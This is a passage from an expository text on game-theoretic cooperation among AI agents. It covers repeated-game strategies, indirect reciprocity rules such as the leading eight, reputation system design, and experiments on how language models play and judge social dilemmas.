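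**Generous tit-for-tat** cooperates with probability *g* after a defection and otherwise copies the partner. After a mistake, each round gives the pair a chance *g* of returning to mutual cooperation. But if *g* is too high, agents gain by defecting. A defector gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in the next round if its partner retaliates, so the strategy deters defection only if 2δ(1 − *g*) ≥ 1. At δ = 0.8, *g* can be at most 0.375.

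**Win-stay, lose-shift** repeats its last move after a payoff of 2 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 0 or 1. If both agents use it and one defects by mistake, that agent gets 3 and defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

The next table shows the points the pair loses from the mistake onward, with δ = 0.8. Full cooperation over the same rounds would earn the pair 10 points more than universal defection, so a loss of 5 points means welfare recovered is 0.5.

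| Strategy of both agents | What follows the mistake | Points lost | Welfare recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Both defect for good | 9.0 | 0.10 |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation | 2.6 | 0.74 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *g* = 1/3 | They take turns until one forgives | 2.1 | 0.79 |

Without mistakes, all four strategies would recover all the welfare. But the strategy that recovers best after a mistake isn't necessarily the one that best deters cheating. Grim trigger punishes most harshly and wastes the most welfare. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly, but a cheat gains 1 point by defecting and then loses only 1 point in the single round of mutual defection that follows. With these payoffs, it deters nobody unless δ is 1. It works better in games where the payoff for mutual cooperation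 is higher than the average of T and P.

Agents can also base their choices on more than the last round. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) simulates populations in which successful strategies spread and new ones appear by mutation. In large populations with frequent mutation, strategies that remember two rounds reached the maximum payoff in almost all the games tested. Strategies that remember one round fell short of that maximum in some games where players do best by taking turns.

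### Why larger groups are harder

With two players, an agent that stops cooperating hurts only the partner it means to punish. In the three-player public goods game, each contribution gives every player half a unit, so withholding one also hurts whoever is still contributing. If one player free-rides, it gets 2 and the two contributors get 1 each. If one contributor then stops contributing to punish it, the free-rider drops to 1.5 and the remaining contributor drops to 0.5. The punisher's own payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, and to the remaining contributor the punishment looks exactly like a second case of free-riding.

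If two players keep contributing while the third free-rides, they each get 1, which is what they would get if nobody contributed. One persistent defector can therefore remove the other two players' whole gain from cooperating.

The required δ rises only moderately with group size. If the pool still grows by half and *n* players share it, grim trigger sustains cooperation only if δ ≥ (*n* − 1.5) / (1.5(*n* − 1)). This threshold is 0.5 for three players, 0.63 for ten and never more than two thirds. Mistakes are a bigger problem. If every player defects by accident 5% of the time, two players get through a round without a mistake 90% of the time, but ten players only 60% of the time. With ten players, a rule that punishes any defection would therefore punish an accident in four rounds out of ten.

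### Which strategies language models use

In early experiments, models cooperated readily but reacted differently to defection. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, but Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had models play short repeated games with each other, simple strategies and people. The models did particularly well in prisoner's dilemma-type games. GPT-4 was especially unforgiving. It defected permanently after its partner defected once, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field.

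A model's moves against one opponent don't show how it would have played against another. Pal and colleagues therefore asked each of five models for its move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked every question 50 times, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The prompts called the two moves L and R so that the wording would not suggest the prisoner's dilemma.

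All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation. Only Llama 3.3 70B ever cooperated after its partner alone had defected, which it did in 13 of 50 trials, much like generous tit-for-tat. GPT-4o played grim trigger. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to win-stay, lose-shift, but it cooperated after mutual defection in only 21 of 50 trials. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after its partner alone had defected, a strategy Pal and colleagues call Forgiver. GPT-5 fell between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift.

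Despite its name, Forgiver retaliates against mistakes. If one of two copies defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting, just as two copies of tit-for-tat do. Forgiver can also be exploited, because an opponent that always defects gets 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, which is the same as under mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, any chance that the game ends early makes defecting the better choice. Pal and colleagues accordingly find that Forgiver is an equilibrium only when the game never ends. It still won 12 of their 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies, none of which had been designed to exploit it.

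The models also differed in how they responded to the continuation probability, δ. Pal and colleagues told them that δ was 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 gave the same answers at all four values. This did no harm to Llama 3.3, because it now played grim trigger, which is an equilibrium for these payoffs whenever δ is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as δ fell, as theory predicts, but their strategies were not equilibria at any of the four values.

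In another test, Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperating from 0 to 10 while keeping the partner's benefit at 10. With few exceptions, the models' strategies were cooperative equilibria only up to a cost of 5. This is the limit for a strategy that punishes with one round of mutual defection, because a player who cheats saves the cost in one round and loses 10 minus the cost in the punishment round. Grim trigger could have sustained cooperation at almost any cost below 10, since δ was at least 0.99.

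Pal and colleagues found a larger effect when they added one sentence telling the models to maximise their own points. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always, while Llama 3.3 played grim trigger. The CoopEval prompts also tell every model to maximise its own points, yet repetition recovered 0.77 of the welfare in the prisoner's dilemma there. CoopEval used mostly different models and stated the continuation probability. Cooperation can serve a player's self-interest in a repeated game, but some models defect when told to pursue their own interest.

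A strategy inferred from one set of prompts may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B resembles generous tit-for-tat in the experiment by Pal and colleagues. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the same model cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent defected, the reverse of reciprocity. Those figures pool ten different games with a known ending, so both results can be right. The difference between them makes it risky to predict a model's behaviour on a platform from its behaviour in one standard game.

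### When a longer memory hurts

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested how much seeing past rounds helps. They had copies of seven open models play the four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied the number of past rounds the models could see from 0 to 80. They told the models that another round would follow with 99% probability, and ran each setting three times.

In the runs with no visible history, the agents knew they would almost certainly face the same partner again but could not react to anything the partner had done. These runs therefore separate the effect of expecting to meet again from the effect of reciprocity. Without visible history, Gemma 3 12B cooperated in 2.7% of its prisoner's dilemma choices. With one visible round, it cooperated in all of them, and the other six models cooperated in at least 99%. Not all of this cooperation depends on reciprocity,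 because Mistral 7B cooperated 81.7% of the time without seeing any history.

With more history, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or more in the other 10. The table gives cooperation rates for some of the steepest declines and for two combinations without a decline.

| Model and game | 2 visible rounds | 10 visible rounds | 80 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
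| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated at every length from one round upward, so most of the damage occurred in the other three games. GPT-OSS-120B struggled in the three-player game, which is consistent with the difficulty of punishing one member of a group. But group size cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation also collapsed in the two-player trust game, where Gemma's average payoff fell from 8.59 to 5.19. With the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues use for this game, welfare recovered would drop from 0.77 to 0.20.

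The content of the history seems to cause the decline. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way. With genuine records, an early defection and the retaliation it provoked stay visible for many rounds, and the models keep responding to them. Asking the models to reason step by step often made the decline worse. In the game with the largest gap, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it.

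Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on reasoning about future rounds of the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, on which it had not trained. They interpret this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Copies of the model also almost never defected against each other, so it is unclear whether the model would still punish a partner that did. If it would not, it would be easy to exploit.

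A platform can decide how much history its agents see. Tewolde and colleagues varied this window between two and four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and found that it made little difference to the effect of repetition. But extending the window from two rounds to five cut GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the same game from 92.1% to 36.2%. A short window limits such collapses, but it also lets a partner that cheats only occasionally regain a clean record within a few rounds.

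## Indirect reciprocity and the rules for judging conduct

Repetition works only between agents that expect to meet again. On a platform with thousands of agents, the data-cleaning agent may serve a different client every time, so a client it cheats has no later round in which to retaliate. Under indirect reciprocity, other agents can retaliate instead, because each agent treats a partner according to how that partner treated others.

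### Three things that resemble it

Suppose agent A can give up 1 point to do a job that would gain agent B 2 points, and B will never be able to repay A. If A does the job, agent C may later do one for A because of it, but only if C knows what A did.

C may get this knowledge from a **reputation system**, which supplies only information. If C helps everyone or no one, whatever their records, A gains nothing from a good record. Agents can also practice indirect reciprocity without such a system, for instance by watching each other's trades.

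In **upstream reciprocity**, A receives help from B and then helps C, like a driver who lets another car in after someone has done the same for them. A ignores C's conduct, so a defector can expect as much help as anyone else, and a self-interested agent has no reason to build a good record.

The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that **community enforcement** can sustain cooperation even if members know nothing about their partners' pasts. Every member cooperates until a partner defects on them, and from then on defects on everyone. One defection therefore spreads from partner to partner until the whole community defects, including on the agent that started it. Fear of this outcome can keep everyone cooperating. But members don't judge each other's conduct, and if defection does spread, most of those who suffer have done nothing wrong.

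The threat weakens as the community grows. Suppose 100 agents play the prisoner's dilemma with a random partner each round and a continuation probability of 0.8. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so an agent that starts defecting meets mostly cooperative partners for several rounds. Even if defection spreads that fast, the agent can expect about 12.1 points, compared with 10 for cooperating. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a donation game in which no pair meets twice and only the two participants see what the donor did. It proves that universal defection is then the only subgame perfect equilibrium, even if the game never ends.

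### Image scoring and the chance of knowing a record

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring, the simplest rule for judging conduct, in 1998. In their version, helping adds to a player's score and refusing subtracts from it. Many later models use the binary version that *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* describes, in which a donor gets a good reputation by helping and a bad one by refusing. Donors help recipients with a good reputation and refuse the others.

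This can deter defection only if donors know enough about their partners. Let *q* be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and suppose that donors help anyone they know nothing about. In a population of such donors, each agent earns *b* − *c* from one turn as donor and one as recipient. A lone defector never pays the cost, but it gets help only from donors that don't know its reputation, so it earns *b*(1 − *q*). Cooperating is better when

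*b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which means *q* > *c*/*b*

With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, donors must know the reputations of more than half of their partners for defection to earn less than cooperation. If this share, *q*, is 0.4, the defector earns 1.2 points and everyone else earns 1. If *q* is 0.8, the defector earns 0.4. The condition has the same form as the one for the repeated donation game, with *q* in place of δ. A platform that cannot make the same agents meet again can therefore try to make their records easy to find.

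The calculation assumes only one defector and no mistakes. Donors therefore almost never have to refuse anyone, so the rule's main weakness doesn't show up in the result.

### Why refusing a defector can be costly

Suppose B has refused to help a good partner, and A then refuses to help B. Under image scoring, A now has a bad reputation because only its refusal counts, so the next agent, C, refuses to help A. A saved 1 point by refusing B but lost the 2 points it would have received from C's help, so it would have done better by helping B.

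The same is true for every donor, since helping earns a good reputation whoever receives the help. A self-interested donor therefore has a reason to help everybody or nobody, but no reason to distinguish between good and bad recipients. But if donors help everybody, B loses nothing by defecting. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) describes this as the dilemma of image scoring, in which donors harm their own reputations if they refuse to help defectors and erode cooperation if they help them.

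An agent that helps everyone, including B, is a second-order free rider. It leaves the punishment of defectors to others, and so keeps its own reputation safe. Without defectors around, such agents earn as much as anyone else, but *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* points out that unconditional helping benefits first-order free riders, who don't help at all. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, defecting is more profitable than helping once more than half of the donors help everyone, even if all the others know and refuse every defector.

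Robert Sugden's standing rule lets agents punish defectors without losing their own good reputation. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains it, everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone who is in good standing. A can therefore refuse to help the defector B, save 1 point, and remain good, so it still gets help from C. The next table shows A's reputation after it meets B under five rules. Under all five, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad.

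| Assessment rule | A helps B | A refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Staying | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derive a test for such rules when everyone shares the same judgements. They first calculate what a good reputation is worth in the long run. If donors help the good and refuse the bad, and the rule ignores the donor's own earlier reputation, the answer is *b*. An agent is a recipient once, on average, between two turns as donor, and its good reputation brings it *b* on that occasion. A donor should therefore help if

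(increase in the chance of a good reputation from helping) × *b* > *c*

Suppose a share μ of all judgements is wrong at random. Helping a good recipient instead of refusing then raises the donor's chance of a good reputation from μ to 1 − μ. Under image scoring, helping a bad recipient raises it by the same amount, so a donor who gains by helping good recipients also gains by helping bad ones. Under simple standing, helping a bad recipient doesn't raise it at all, so the donor refuses. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, a donor gains by helping a good recipient when (1 − 2μ) × 2 > 1, so under simple standing donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones as long as fewer than a quarter of judgements are wrong.

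Image scoring would do badly even if donors followed it against their own interest. Take a population without defectors, in which every donor helps the good and refuses the bad, 5% of judgements are wrong, and *h* is the share of agents with a good reputation. A donor that meets a good recipient helps and gets a good reputation 95% of the time. A donor that meets a bad one refuses and gets a good reputation 5% of the time. In the long run, *h* = 0.95*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*), so *h* is 0.5. Half the requests for help fail, and welfare recovered is 0.5. A lower error rate only delays this result. Under simple standing, donors who refuse the bad keep their good reputation, so both *h* and welfare recovered are 0.95.

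### The leading eight

These rules differ in the information they use. A first-order rule such as image scoring uses only the donor's action. A second-order rule such as simple standing also uses the recipient's reputation, so it can distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one. A third-order rule adds the donor's own reputation before the action. Tewolde and colleagues tested two reputation mechanisms. Reputation− shows only a partner's own recent interactions. Reputation+ also supplies the context that second-order rules need, but it performed weakly in their tests.

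A third-order rule gives a verdict in each of eight cases, because the donor and the recipient can each be good or bad and the donor can help or refuse. There are therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. There are also 16 ways to decide whom to help, which makes 4,096 combinations. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched them all and, in papers from 2004 and 2006, identified eight that sustain almost full cooperation and that no other way of acting can invade.

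These "leading eight" agree on five of the eight verdicts. A donor that helps a good recipient becomes or stays good, so bad agents can regain a good reputation. A donor that refuses a good recipient becomes or stays bad. A good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good, so it can punish without losing its good reputation. Image scoring would mark that donor as bad. The eight rules differ in the three remaining cases.

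| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

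Under L1 and L2, a bad donor should help a bad recipient, because helping restores the donor's good reputation and refusing does not, while under the other six rules it should refuse. Only simple standing and stern judging ignore the donor's earlier reputation, so second-order information is enough for them. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that stern judging emerged in a model where rules competed through selection and mutation. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, since in every situation exactly one action earns a good reputation.

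### When observers disagree

The success of the leading eight depends on the assumption that everyone always agrees on who is good. Suppose instead that C has misread an earlier trade and believes that the defector B is good. When A refuses to help B, C concludes that A has mistreated a good partner, and later refuses to help A. Observers who still consider A good then conclude that C has mistreated a good partner. One misreading has damaged the reputations of both A and C, even though everyone applied the same rule honestly.

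*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated 50 players who each kept their own list of who was good. A player had a 90% chance of learning about any donation decision between two others and a 5% chance of misreading it. A player who helped lost 1 point, and the recipient gained 5. Players could follow one of the leading eight strategies, always help or always refuse, and they tended to imitate those who earned more.

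Most of the eight rules failed. Players used L3, L4, L5 and L6 less than 1% of the time, and defectors took over. Under these four rules, a bad donor earns a good reputation by refusing to help another bad player, so defectors can regain good reputations by defecting on each other. When defectors made up a third of the population, followers of these rules considered between 31% and 50% of them good. Under stern judging, opinions also eventually became random. Under L8, everybody ended up considering everybody bad. That rule persisted half of the time, but its followers never helped anyone.

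L1 and L7 did somewhat better, with players following them 30% and 24% of the time. Each went through a cycle in which unconditional helpers, the second-order free riders, displaced the rule's followers, defectors exploited the helpers, and the rule then returned. Only consistent standing stayed common, at 89% of the time. Like stern judging, it always gives a donor exactly one way to earn a good reputation, but under it two players with bad reputations should cooperate, which helps them recover. Even where consistent standing was common, the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

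One remedy for disagreement is to let agents share their opinions. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which randomly chosen agents copy another agent's opinion of somebody before they act on it. After an average of one exchange per agent, the probability that two agents disagree falls to 37% of its initial value, and after an average of three it falls to 5%. A central judge whose verdicts everyone accepts would remove disagreement altogether, but its mistakes would affect everyone.

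Graded reputations can also help. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces the labels good and bad with finer scores, so a single misread trade need not ruin a good partner's reputation. Nowak and Sigmund's original image scoring also used graded scores, which the binary version dropped.

Another approach is forgiveness, which limited the damage from mistakes in repeated games. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* considers two forms, in which donors sometimes help a recipient with a bad reputation or observers sometimes overlook a bad act. Forgiveness is more complicated here than between two partners, because an observer that randomly overlooks a bad act will disagree with those that did not.

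In *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) propose a staying rule, under which observers leave a donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient is bad. This avoids some contested judgements, but observers must still agree on which recipients are bad. The staying rule is L7, which lasted only 24% of the time in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues.

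Roberts changes how donors and recipients are matched rather than the rule for judging them. When donors could choose whom in their group to help, or help nobody, the model reached almost full cooperation even with image scoring, whereas with random pairing cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles. A donor that can pick a good partner doesn't have to damage its own reputation by refusing a bad one. Many platforms could offer this choice, but it helps little when an agent can only accept or decline the jobs it receives.

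### How language models judge

Agents on a platform can read the same record and still disagree, because different models may apply different assessment rules. Pires and colleagues tested 21 models released up to early 2025. They wrote 43,200 short descriptions in which one person, the donor, either helped another or refused, varying the names and the kind of help, such as money or food. They told the model whether the recipient had a good or a bad reputation and asked for a one-word verdict on the donor.

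When the recipient was good, every model except Llama 2 7B largely agreed that helping was good and refusing was bad. When the recipient was bad, most models still approved of helping but varied in how often they approved of refusing, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models in a family tended to be closer to simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B were between image scoring and shunning, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule.

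Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who all adopted a model's verdicts. Each person always helped, never helped or helped only those judged good, and more profitable behaviour spread by imitation. The benefit of helping was five times the cost. The cooperation rate in a donation game equals welfare recovered, so the results can be compared directly with those for the other mechanisms. With public reputations, a population recovered about 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing, 0.51 under image scoring and 0.24 under shunning. The verdicts of most models led to values between 0.5 and 0.75.

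Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts produced more cooperation than any other model's when reputations were public, but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts sustained a moderate level of cooperation in both settings. It judged much like image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation and so leaves agents less to disagree about. A platform therefore needs to decide whether all agents will share a judge's verdicts before it can choose a good judge.

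Small inconsistencies also mattered. GPT-4o was close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of refusing to help a good recipient, and cooperation under its verdicts was low. The verdicts of nearly all the models also varied with the gender and cultural background suggested by the names, and even more with the context of the request. In a reputation system, this variation would give some agents a worse record than others for the same conduct.

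Instructions can change the rule a model uses to judge conduct. When Pires and colleagues told a smaller set of models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards image scoring. That is the wrong direction when reputations are public, because image scoring then recovers about half of the welfare, while stern judging recovers nearly all of it. Asking the models to imagine themselves in the donor's place had no consistent effect. Phi-4 became more lenient, while Llama 3.1 8B became stricter.

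These figures describe people who follow one model's advice without question. A platform would probably use several models to judge AI agents, and newer ones than those in the study. The judges could then disagree more. The simulations model this disagreement only as noise around a shared rule.

### One bad member in a group

In a group, a player may face good and bad partners at the same time and can't help one without helping the other. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the search for stable rules to three-player public goods games. An assessment rule for these games needs twelve verdicts, because a player's two partners can be both good, both bad or one of each.

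The most robust rules follow a principle that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt". If both partners are good, a player should contribute, and earns a bad reputation otherwise. If exactly one is bad, a good player should contribute nothing and keeps its good reputation. This principle fixes five of the twelve verdicts and leaves the other seven open, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules. Each has one matching way of acting, and all 128 combinations always recovered over 0.9 of the possible welfare in the range of games where they were stable.

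These rules had the clearest advantage when cooperation was only slightly profitable. Wei and colleagues found 656 stable cooperative combinations of a rule and a way of acting when the pool doubled. 250 remained when the pool grew by half, as it does in CoopEval, only the 128 when it grew by a tenth, and 24 when it grew by 2%.

With reputations, a player that stops contributing as a punishment no longer looks like a second free-rider, because everyone can see that the group contained a bad member. But the innocent third player still loses out. If 5% of the population is bad, a good player meets at least one bad partner in almost 10% of its groups, and contributions should stop in all of them.

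Recovery can also be harder in groups than in pairs. Under 12 of the 128 combinations, the population has a tipping point. If too few players are good at the start, bad players rarely find the partners they need to restore their reputations, and the population moves towards universal defection. In pairwise games, the share of good players settles at the same level under a given rule, wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues found that the tipping point exists only when observers mistake good players for bad much more often than the reverse.

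Wei and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in the three-player game, 50 times for each case, with neutral labels for the two actions. Given only the rules of the game and the reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, as under image scoring. They then also gave the models either a summary of what the leading eight have in common or the goal of sustaining cooperation while resisting free-riders. With this addition, the models approved of withholding more often when both partners had bad reputations, but still only in a minority of cases when just one did.

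That leniency affects the most important case, in which a player has exactly one bad partner. With 5% bad players, this happens in 9.5% of a player's groups, while two bad partners occur in only 0.25%. If the judge disapproves of withholding when one partner is bad, good players have to keep contributing to protect their reputations, and the bad player still collects its share. Wei and colleagues conclude that such models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation in the long run. They tested the models only as judges, so their results don't show whether agents built on them would exploit the leniency.

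### Learning to earn a reputation

An agent may also have to learn by trial and error how its conduct affects its reputation. This is difficult because the reward arrives late and through others. When A helps B, A's reputation improves, which may lead C to help A many rounds later. A's reputation may also affect how observers judge C for helping, and thus how others treat C. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, call this the influence attribution problem. In their tests, standard learning methods could not trace a reward back to the act that had earned it. Where the best behaviour depended on the partner's reputation, agents trained with these methods ended up treating everyone the same, and in the main test they helped almost nobody.

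In Lin and colleagues' method, the learner builds its own model of the other agents. It uses public observations to estimate how each agent treats partners with different reputations and how that agent judges what it sees. It then links these estimates into a chain from its own action, to the other agents' judgements of that action, to how they later treat the learner. It can differentiate along this chain to calculate how a slightly more generous action would change its total reward, which includes no bonus for cooperating.

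In the main test, the learner decided how much to help each partner and what to report about its donors. It faced one agent that always defected and another that cooperated more when both sides' reputations were better. The learner earned 99% of the payoff that full cooperation would have brought. The other agents' behaviour was fixed, so the result applies to a newcomer joining a community where reputations already count. It doesn't show that a group of learners would develop indirect reciprocity together.

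When Lin and colleagues let each pair meet only once in each role, which ruled out direct reciprocity, the payoff fell from 99% to 79%. The learner still adjusted its help to its partners' reputations, but its reports no longer varied with what the partner had done. It still had a reason to earn a good reputation, but it had little to gain from reporting accurately on a donor it would not face again.

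## Reputation systems: who records, who reports and who can lie

Agents can apply an assessment rule only to trades they know about. On a platform with thousands of agents, each agent sees almost none of the others' trades, so it depends on records and reports. Whoever supplies these may have a reason to lie.

### The parts of a reputation system

Suppose the data-cleaning agent sends a client a worthless file. This will cost it something later only if the platform has five things in place:

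- a lasting **identity** that links the agent's trades to one another
- a **record** of what it did
- a **judgement** on that conduct
- a **channel** that carries the judgement to agents it has yet to meet
- a **use**, which is whatever those agents then do differently

Agents can use reputation records for reciprocity, as when a stranger refuses an agent a favour because it cheated someone else. They can also use them simply to choose partners. Suppose eight of ten agents always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and two always defect. With random pairing, a cooperator averages 1.56 points a round and a defector 2.78. If the cooperators read the records and trade only among themselves, they get 2 points each, and the two defectors, who can trade only with each other, get 1 each.

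No agent in this example reciprocates, because each treats all its partners alike. The sorting alone leaves welfare recovered at 0.8, since the same eight agents cooperate as before. But defecting now earns less than cooperating, and if that leads the two defectors to cooperate, welfare recovered rises to 1. A reputation system can therefore restore welfare without indirect reciprocity, although the distinction depends partly on how the terms are defined. Roberts describes partner choice as a driver of indirect reciprocity.

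### Four ways to keep a record

| Design | Who records | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full public history | The platform | A view of every trade and its quality | Readers get lost in it or judge it differently |
| Summary score | Clients, through ratings | A rule for whose ratings count | It hides reasons, and false ratings shift it |
| Gossip | Witnesses, in messages | Witnesses who report, and a shared language | Witnesses lie or stay silent |
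| Private memory | Each agent for itself | Frequent meetings in a small population | It contains nothing about strangers |

A **full public history** gives agents the least opportunity to lie, because they don't write it. But a platform can log only what it can observe. It can record that a translation arrived, but may have no way to check its quality. Readers also have to deal with the length, and longer histories often lowered cooperation in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

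A **summary score** is quick to read, but an agent with a good score can cheat several clients before it falls much. An agent with a hundred ratings of 100 can cheat eleven clients, each of whom rates it 0, and still average above 90. The score also can't show whether an agent refused a good partner or a known cheat.

An agent that relies on **private memory** doesn't have to trust anyone else, but it knows only the partners it has already dealt with. If it has traded with 50 of 1,000 others, it knows about 5% of the partners it may meet next, while donors need to know half when the benefit is twice the cost. In a group of twenty, an agent can quickly reach that level from memory alone.

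**Gossip** extends what each agent knows beyond its own trades, at the price of trusting the witnesses.

### Starting again under a new name

All four designs fail if a cheat can return under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If members can freely take new names, a cheat can change its name after every trade and always look like a newcomer. The members' best defence is to distrust all newcomers until they earn trust, which also hurts honest newcomers.

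Suppose that in a donation game, a donor gives up 1 point to give the recipient 2, and every agent has one turn in each role per round. Each agent stays for another round with probability 0.8, and a newcomer replaces each one that leaves. If members help newcomers at once, a cheat that never helps and keeps changing its name gets 2 points a round, while an honest agent nets 1.

If newcomers have to help others for one round before anyone helps them, a member that cheats and takes a new name saves 1 point but loses 2 points of help in the next round, worth 1.6 after allowing for the chance that it leaves first. This one-round wait is enough to deter cheating. But a fifth of the agents are newcomers at any time, so even though nobody cheats, a fifth of the possible help never happens and welfare recovered is 0.80.

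Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to avoid this loss. One is an entry fee, which in this example would deter cheats at 1.25 points per name and would waste nothing if the members shared the proceeds. The other is to have an intermediary that everyone trusts issue each person one free name that they cannot replace. For AI agents, the platform would have to issue the name to the person or company behind the agent, since one operator can run any number of copies.

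### False praise and false blame

A cheat can also keep its name and falsify the record. It may praise itself through a second account, or a competitor may accuse an honest agent of cheating. Let *f* be the chance that a donor who refuses a good recipient still ends up with a good reputation because of false praise. Let *g* be the chance that a donor who helps ends up with a bad one because of false blame. Helping then raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − *f* − *g*, and by the test that Glynatsi and colleagues derived, a donor should help if

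(1 − *f* − *g*) × *b* > *c*

With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, helping is worthwhile for the helper only if the chance that a refusal earns false praise and the chance that a good deed earns false blame add up to less than one half. If those chances are 30% and 25%, they add up to 55%, and the helper does better by refusing.

False praise and false blame weaken the incentive to help equally, but only false blame lowers welfare directly. Helping an agent with an undeserved good reputation still adds *b* − *c* to total welfare, like any other donation, while that gain is lost when an agent is refused help because of an undeserved bad reputation.

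### Gossip among strangers

Zhu and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can sustain cooperation through gossip alone. Their system, ALIGN, uses a donation game in which no two agents meet twice and each agent alternates between donor and recipient.

Defecting is the only equilibrium of this game when outsiders learn nothing about the donor's choice. With a known last round, that remains true even when everybody sees everything. If the game never ends and everybody sees every choice, cooperation can be an equilibrium. A donor that cooperates pays *c* now, receives *b* in its next turn, pays *c* again in the turn after that, and so on. Let γ be the weight an agent gives to the next step compared with the present one, which plays the same role as the continuation probability. Cooperating is then worth

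−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*) / (1 − γ²)

A known defector gets 0 from then on, so cooperating is worthwhile if γ ≥ *c*/*b*. Zhu and colleagues claim the same condition holds for gossip, where only the recipient sees the choice and then posts a public message about it.

In the equilibrium with gossip, a recipient's payoff doesn't depend on what it reports, so it has no reason either to lie or to be honest, and a small bribe from the donor would buy a false report. The learner in Lin and colleagues' study was in a similar position when it stopped reporting accurately on donors it would not face again.

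The strategy in the proof also has the same flaw as image scoring, because recipients report every refusal as a defection, even when the recipient is a known cheat. Messages that distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones would repair the argument. Recipients could make that distinction in free text but not with a label that only names the action.

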